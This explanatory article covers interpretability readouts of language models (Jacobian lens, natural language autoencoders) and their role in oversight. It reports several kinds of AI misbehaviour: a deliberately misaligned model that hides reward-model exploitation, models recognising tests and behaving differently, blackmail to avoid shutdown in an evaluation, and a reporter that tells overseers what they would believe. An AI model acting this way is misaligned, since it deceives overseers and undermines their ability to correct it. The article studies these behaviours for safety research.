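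Results from the Jacobian lens suggest why a model might get the arithmetic right but describe its method wrongly. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. A model could report these intermediate results correctly and still have nothing in its J-space about how it got from 4 and 17 to 21. If asked for its method, it would have to rely on what people usually write about addition. This explanation is speculative, but it fits what Neel Nanda says about the lens. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote another of the reviews, says it finds the variables a model stores and should reveal little about how the model computes them.

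The lens may not find the numbers the model calculates with. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping one word's direction for another's changes the answers to several questions about the same thing. For countries, a swap such as France for China gave the expected capital, language or other fact in 42 of 48 trials. Swaps never gave the expected answers to simple questions about small numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of them does not match the directions for the number words.

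A model may also leave out something in its J-space. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They had it answer again, but wrote the start of the answer themselves so that it picked the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens. In 88% of cases, the model still argued for that option, so a reader would see no sign of the conflict.

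### Reports of injected thoughts

A model can correctly name the language of a passage without observing itself, because any reader could do the same. Researchers who study introspection therefore need internal states that cannot be inferred from the text. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), Lindsey created such states in 2025 by adding "thoughts" directly to models' activations, and the models could at least sometimes detect and describe them.

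Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this test with their word directions. They added the direction for "lightning" while Sonnet 4.5 was reading a question about whether it detected an injected thought. The model named lightning as the thought without having mentioned it earlier in its answer. Across 100 different concepts, it named the right one in most trials. They then switched off the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that best copy J-space content from one token to another. This reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. The reports therefore depend on the copying heads, which is good evidence that the model isn't just guessing.

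A model's report of its own activity can be hard to tell from an invention. In one test, the researchers injected no thought but began the model's answer with a claim to have detected one. The most likely next word was "elephant", which had already been near the top of the lens's list while the model was reading the question. The model may therefore have correctly named something that was active, even though the claim that someone had injected it was false. Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the test can't show whether the model would have detected anything unprompted.

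Descriptions of experience are weaker evidence of introspection. When the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions from some of the middle layers, the model still wrote fluently about itself, but more flatly and mechanically. The same happened when it described an imagined person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space seems to support vivid language about experience, whether or not the model is writing about itself.

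### What a list of tokens leaves out

The lens can only identify concepts whose names are single tokens. It showed only "black" while a model read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, and "phot" for an unspoken step about photosynthesis. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also made directions for about 12,700 common words by averaging activations at points where each word would naturally come next. This version found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis". It also found directions for composers whose names span several tokens. Replacing the Tchaikovsky direction with the Beethoven one changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. The fragments were therefore a limitation of the lens, not evidence that the model lacked the concept of blackmail.

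Even with a better vocabulary, a list of words leaves out how the words relate to each other. From "Alice", "Bob", "lent" and "book", a reader can't tell who lent the book to whom. Some lists also make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether the words are noise, reflect a concept without a single-token name, or have a meaning the researchers failed to recognize.

The vocabulary also makes it hard to count concepts. In the third review, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, point out that a vocabulary may have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" but none for "sheepdog", even though the model might have one concept of a dog and another of a sheepdog. Dehaene and Naccache similarly suspect that the 25 active directions represent far fewer ideas. When the model read lists of unrelated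 words, only about six of the words it had read were in the lens's top 25 at any point, and only one or two in any one layer.

Nanda and two colleagues tried to replicate the study on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 texts to calculate the lens. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but swapping words had only a weak positive effect on what the model reported. The experiments on translation and spelling mistakes worked, while those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of errors in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. For questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, so it is unclear whether Qwen used the step. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy.

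Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase, such as "what does it mean". These tended to appear in the lens when the model read something ambiguous, such as a crossword clue or a line of verse. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognized the pun. When the researchers steered it away from these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. The finding is preliminary, and removing the tokens' directions instead of steering against them had little effect. But Nanda suspects that English-language models have the same content, which the lens can't show because the English phrase takes several tokens. If so, how much of a model's activity appears expressible in words depends partly on how engineers divided text into tokens.

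### Why 10% and 60% to 80% can both be right

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. Natural language autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variation in Claude models' activations from written descriptions, but this figure measures something different. Gurnee and colleagues built an intermediate method, the oracle lens, which uses short phrases instead of single tokens.

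| | J-space | Oracle lens | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | about 25 tokens | a short list of phrases | up to a few hundred words of prose |
| How it becomes an activation | a sum of fixed word directions | a sum of phrase directions from a model trained beforehand | a guess by a language model trained together with the describer |
| What the figure measures | variance explained beyond random directions | variance explained after rescaling all directions to vary equally | improvement over guessing the average activation |
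| Result | at most 10% | 31% | 60% to 80% |

The amount of information in the longest description is probably not the main reason it does best. A choice of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 330 bits, and storing the strength of each with 8 bits adds 200, for a total of 530. A description of 150 tokens carries only about 250 bits at the rough rate used earlier for readable prose, yet the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B recovers about 75% of the variation from descriptions of that length.

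How each method turns words back into an activation probably matters more, because two methods could correctly report different figures for the same activation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is reading the French word for butter in a recipe. The direction for "butter" accounts for 8% of the variance in its activation. Another 62% reflects what usually accompanies such a text, including French grammar and the style of recipes, and the remaining 30% is unpredictable. A list with the word "butter" then recovers 8%. A description that mentions a French recipe and the current word could recover 70%, because a trained reconstructor can fill in what normally goes with them.

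Neither figure measures the share of the model's activity that words can express. The lower one leaves out everything that takes more than a few tokens to describe. The higher one includes whatever the reconstructor can infer from the description, even if the description doesn't mention it or makes false claims about it. Variance is also a poor guide to importance, as the J-space's large effect on reports shows. *J-Space* adds that 10% of the variance does not mean 10% of the information or of the activation's dimensions.

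### What only an outsider can describe

An outside observer can describe things in a model that the model apparently doesn't have ready to report. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with the features of sparse autoencoders, at most about 15% of the features in any layer lined up closely with a few word directions, not counting those that simply trigger the next token. Many of the others handled routine grammar and formatting. One responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. That feature is easy to describe in English, but the words the lens lists for it have nothing to do with page ranges.

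Researchers have an advantage over the model because they can compare thousands of texts that activate a feature, while the model processes one text at a time. They can also change the activations and observe the effects, which is how they found that the Claude model's account of addition was wrong. In the injection tests, the model had an advantage over anyone who could only read the text, because it named a concept that the text didn't reveal. But researchers with access to the activations could have found that concept too, so the tests don't show that the model has any information about itself that others couldn't get.

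The experiments also do not show the limits of what a model can describe about its own activity. The remainders in the swapping experiments came from concepts with ordinary names, such as sports and animals. In a harder test, researchers would amplify the page-range feature in a text without citations and ask the model what had changed. If it mentioned page numbers, it could describe at least some activity that starts outside the J-space. If it failed, researchers could train it on correct answers for other features and test it again, to find out whether it lacked access to the feature or only practice describing it.

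## What the limits of description mean for oversight

People who oversee an AI system usually have ordinary questions, such as whether it finished a task or only made the task look finished. The system may have the information needed to answer, but represent it using concepts its overseers don't have. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to report this information truthfully.

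### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good to them. But under some plans, a thief could put a fake picture in front of the camera and leave with the diamond, and the footage would still look perfect. If the predictor correctly predicts this footage, it must represent the tampering somewhere.

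An obvious remedy is to train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the training answers, so the training can only include cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that might result. A direct translator looks for the diamond in the predictor's own representation of the world. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator checks whether there is a diamond at any point inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

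| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | empty stand | "no" | "no" |
| A thief fakes the picture and takes it | diamond | "no" | "yes" |

If the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, they can't label the third case correctly, so training has to rely on cases like the first two. Both reporters get perfect scores on those cases, so researchers can't tell from the scores which one they have. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

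The overseers could reject the plan based on a truthful "no", without understanding how the thief fooled the camera. English can therefore express the answer they need, even if the trick relies on physics that nobody knows. The hard part is connecting the English word to the predictor's own concepts.

Training a reporter, a model that answers questions about what a predictor knows, gets harder as the predictor's concepts become less like human ones. One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe, has to contain a model of how people reason, while a translator, which reports what the predictor knows, needs only a rule for finding the object it is asked about, such as a diamond. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields instead of objects, that rule could become more complicated than a model of a person,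 and the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for proposals, but no general solution has appeared. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy of rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what actually happens. A human simulator has to give the same answers in two worlds with identical footage, even if the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. But a reporter whose answers differ could be responding to some other difference between the worlds. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which introduces a later project on the problem, the most common way to investigate what a model represents is still some version of asking it.

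Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) partly avoid this problem. Their main training rewards descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt accurately, so a description gets no extra reward for matching what people believe. But the warm start uses summaries containing another model's guesses, based only on the text, about what a language model would be "thinking". This is uncomfortably close to what a human simulator does, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it introduces unknown biases.

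### What text readouts found in 2026 audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training texts included documents describing a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of these programs, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide this. The auditor was another AI agent, which had to establish that the misaligned model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

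Agents with an NLA found this root cause without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and applied the NLA to the answer. The NLA's descriptions referred to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

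The result depended on several favourable conditions. The NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned from the invented documents, although the text used to train it as an NLA contained none of them. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. When agents could search only the texts from the first stage of training, they often found the documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and an NLA gave them no advantage. The hidden idea had an ordinary English name, so the test doesn't show whether an NLA would reveal a concept without one.

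NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, which they confirmed by finding some in the training data where the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

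The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. A model that recognises this may behave better than it would in real use. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and asked a grader model whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. In 7 of these 10, the model never mentioned being tested in its own text.

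The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), which gives an idea of the noise floor. In both, people were discussing how to design evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% means little. One description in 50 is enough to trigger a flag, so a false alarm in only one description per thousand would also produce a rate of about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049).

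Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the rates can be compared between evaluations, but that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The best evidence that the method measures something real is therefore how the rates change. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test also moved the rates in the expected direction.

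The Jacobian lens, which lists words a model is disposed to output, gave similar results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a score based on how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appear in the lens. At the start of the model's turns, this score distinguished positions flagged by the NLA method from other positions with an AUC of 0.85 (chance is 0.5). But both methods use the same model's activations and may share some errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with something observable would be.

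### Worrying readouts and clean ones

A worrying readout is a reason to investigate, and the investigation may lead to a milder explanation. In one audit, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Some NLA descriptions referred to deception, which could suggest that the model had planned to mislead the user, but these references appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output. The graphs indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and that it relied on this earlier answer more than on the calculator's. The researchers concluded that the model had probably noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive the user.

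Repetition can help an overseer decide which readouts to pursue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims in NLA descriptions were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby tokens. But they could check this only for claims about the text. Claims about what the model is thinking, which matter most to an auditor, might not follow the same pattern.

A readout that shows no problem supports a much weaker conclusion than one that does. In a test where a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, the NLA method detected the model's awareness of being tested less often than that awareness appeared in the model's own text. This is partly because the method sampled only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement didn't mention a test.

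A clean readout is hard to interpret. Suppose a model secretly misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 conversations, so that without a readout the chance of misbehaviour in any one conversation is 1%. Suppose also that a readout wrongly looks worrying in 4% of the other 9,900. The table shows how a readout changes that chance.

| Share of misbehaviour the readout detects | Chance of misbehaviour after a worrying readout | Chance after a clean readout |
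|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

A clean result is quite reassuring if the readout detects 80% of the misbehaviour, but if it detects only 5%, a clean result is almost no evidence that the model is behaving well. Overseers can estimate the rate of false alarms from ordinary conversations, but to estimate the detection rate they need known examples of secret misbehaviour. Behaviour that training has made automatic may also occur outside the part of the model's activity that it can put into words.

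Researchers can create known examples of misalignment by deliberately training a model to be misaligned. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model trained to exploit biases in reward models. The lens's output included "reward" and "bias" near the start of the model's answers, even on unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared for a version without the hidden objective. Neel Nanda, in an outside review of the study, warns that this kind of training may cause a model to represent the planted subject all the time. If so, a method could reliably detect planted objectives and still miss one that developed in some other way.

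### Checks that do not need a good description

Linear probes can detect a known property without anyone describing how the model represents it. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) say in *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that developers are starting to use probes in some products. Probes need little compute, and because a probe only computes a weighted sum, it has much less room to make things up than a language model that writes paragraphs. But each probe covers only the property someone trained it to detect. The vault problem also applies to probes, since a probe is a simple kind of reporter. If people label the training examples, a probe for tampering may learn to detect whatever looks like tampering to them.

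Behavioural tests require no access to the model's activations. An overseer puts the model in a situation where it could misbehave and watches what it does. This works badly if the model recognises the test and adjusts its behaviour, which Taylor and colleagues say already threatens the validity of some audits. More realistic tests should help, and overseers can use the readouts to help decide which tests most need rewriting.

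Causal interventions can show whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In a blackmail test similar to the one above, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. The share of responses in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most of the other responses, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test.

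Nanda is more cautious about this experiment, because removing the directions may simply stop the model from writing words such as "test", and what a model writes affects what it does next. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail in the original runs, even when it hadn't mentioned a test. Removing the directions increased blackmail whether or not their labels are right. Researchers can also steer a model without labelling individual directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this using the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and its activations on a matched prompt.

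Overseers can sometimes ignore a system's reasons and check the outcome. If the system guards a vault, someone can open the vault and look. A computer can check a formal proof without any account of how the prover found it. Checking the outcome is the best option when the result is easy to inspect and a bad one can be undone. It is much less useful when a flaw in a program will cause damage only years later, or when a plan leaves no evidence.

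More sensors would let overseers check more, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would be enough against a system capable of sophisticated plans. They also think it would be dangerous to rely on adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. Taylor and colleagues similarly think that monitoring only a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight where harmful actions are obvious, but isn't sufficient.

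### When the system has a concept the overseer lacks

One response is to teach the overseer. The study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves gives some reason to think that experts can learn a machine's concepts from examples, and AI assistants might speed up the teaching. Christiano and colleagues expect cost to be an obstacle. In their example, a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does could be far more expensive to train than a future version of AlphaFold, which only predicts protein shapes. If explanations cost much more than predictions, developers will be tempted to do without them, and people's understanding will fall further behind with each new system.

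People could instead use a trusted model as an interpreter. It would report what the concept implies for things they care about, such as whether the diamond is safe, without having to teach them the concept. But a weaker model that people have good reason to trust may not have learned the concept either, and a model capable enough to learn it may be no easier to trust than the original model.

An NLA is a compromise, because it keeps much of the knowledge of the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that its descriptions might be honest even where the original model's would not be, since its training rewards it for capturing what is in the activation. That would help against deliberate lying, but NLAs also produce many false claims with no sign of intent. Researchers could test an interpreter on facts they have hidden in a system, including some that a person would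 get wrong from the visible evidence. Those cases would distinguish a translator from a simulator, at least for the kinds of facts researchers thought to hide.

Overseers can also decline to rely on anything they cannot check. They could allow a system to carry out only plans that people can follow, or plans whose results people can verify before any harm is done. This would lose some of the benefit of a superhuman system, just as a chess player would be weaker if they played only the AlphaZero moves that a coach could explain. Such a rule makes much more sense for decisions that nobody can reverse than for chess, where it is unnecessary because a bad move can only lose a game.

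The difficulty is getting everyone to follow the rule. Christiano and colleagues worry that if systems with incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, someone will deploy them despite the risks. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in AI capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. A single cautious developer can't ensure this if its competitors gain an advantage by giving up scrutiny, so it seems that rules would have to apply to all of them.

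### How much should rest on interpretability

The simplest way to monitor many current models is to read their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing more in this method and using it alongside existing safety methods. They called it imperfect, like every other known method of oversight, and warned that it may be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

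This fragility is now a main argument for relying more on interpretability. Nanda explains that written reasoning is informative because models can't complete all the steps of a hard problem without writing some of them down. As models become able to do more without writing, they could leave out the most worrying steps. Nanda does not expect this monitoring to work forever, and therefore considers techniques for reading a model's working memory extremely useful as a backup. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, reviewing the same study, call such "mind reading" crucial for aligning models with ethical behaviour.

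Evidence from late 2026 makes the need for a backup more urgent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on AISI's pre-release tests of leading models. The researchers found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

*Loss of Oversight*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, however, calls methods that examine a model's internals promising but not mature enough to make up for losses of oversight elsewhere. Even people who like these tools see limits to them. Nanda thinks the Jacobian lens is clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough, partly because a plan may depend on a concept that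 has no single-token name.

So both sides want several methods, and they differ mainly over how much to rely on the internal ones. That depends partly on how many important concepts lack a human equivalent, which the experts in the AISI interviews disagreed about. Better explainers may be able to capture most of what current descriptions miss if there are few such concepts, but if there are many, even a much better NLA would give overseers the nearest familiar description, and they could not tell from the text that anything was missing.

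The usefulness of text readouts for oversight also depends on how developers build future models. Some models may do their long reasoning in lists of numbers instead of written words. Nanda thinks readouts could be even more valuable for such models, but doubts that methods that translate activity into language would keep working after extensive training to reason this way. The model's representations might drift away from the directions that now correspond to words. The text readouts of 2026 would then fail because, like written reasoning, they depend on models continuing to work in something close to human language.
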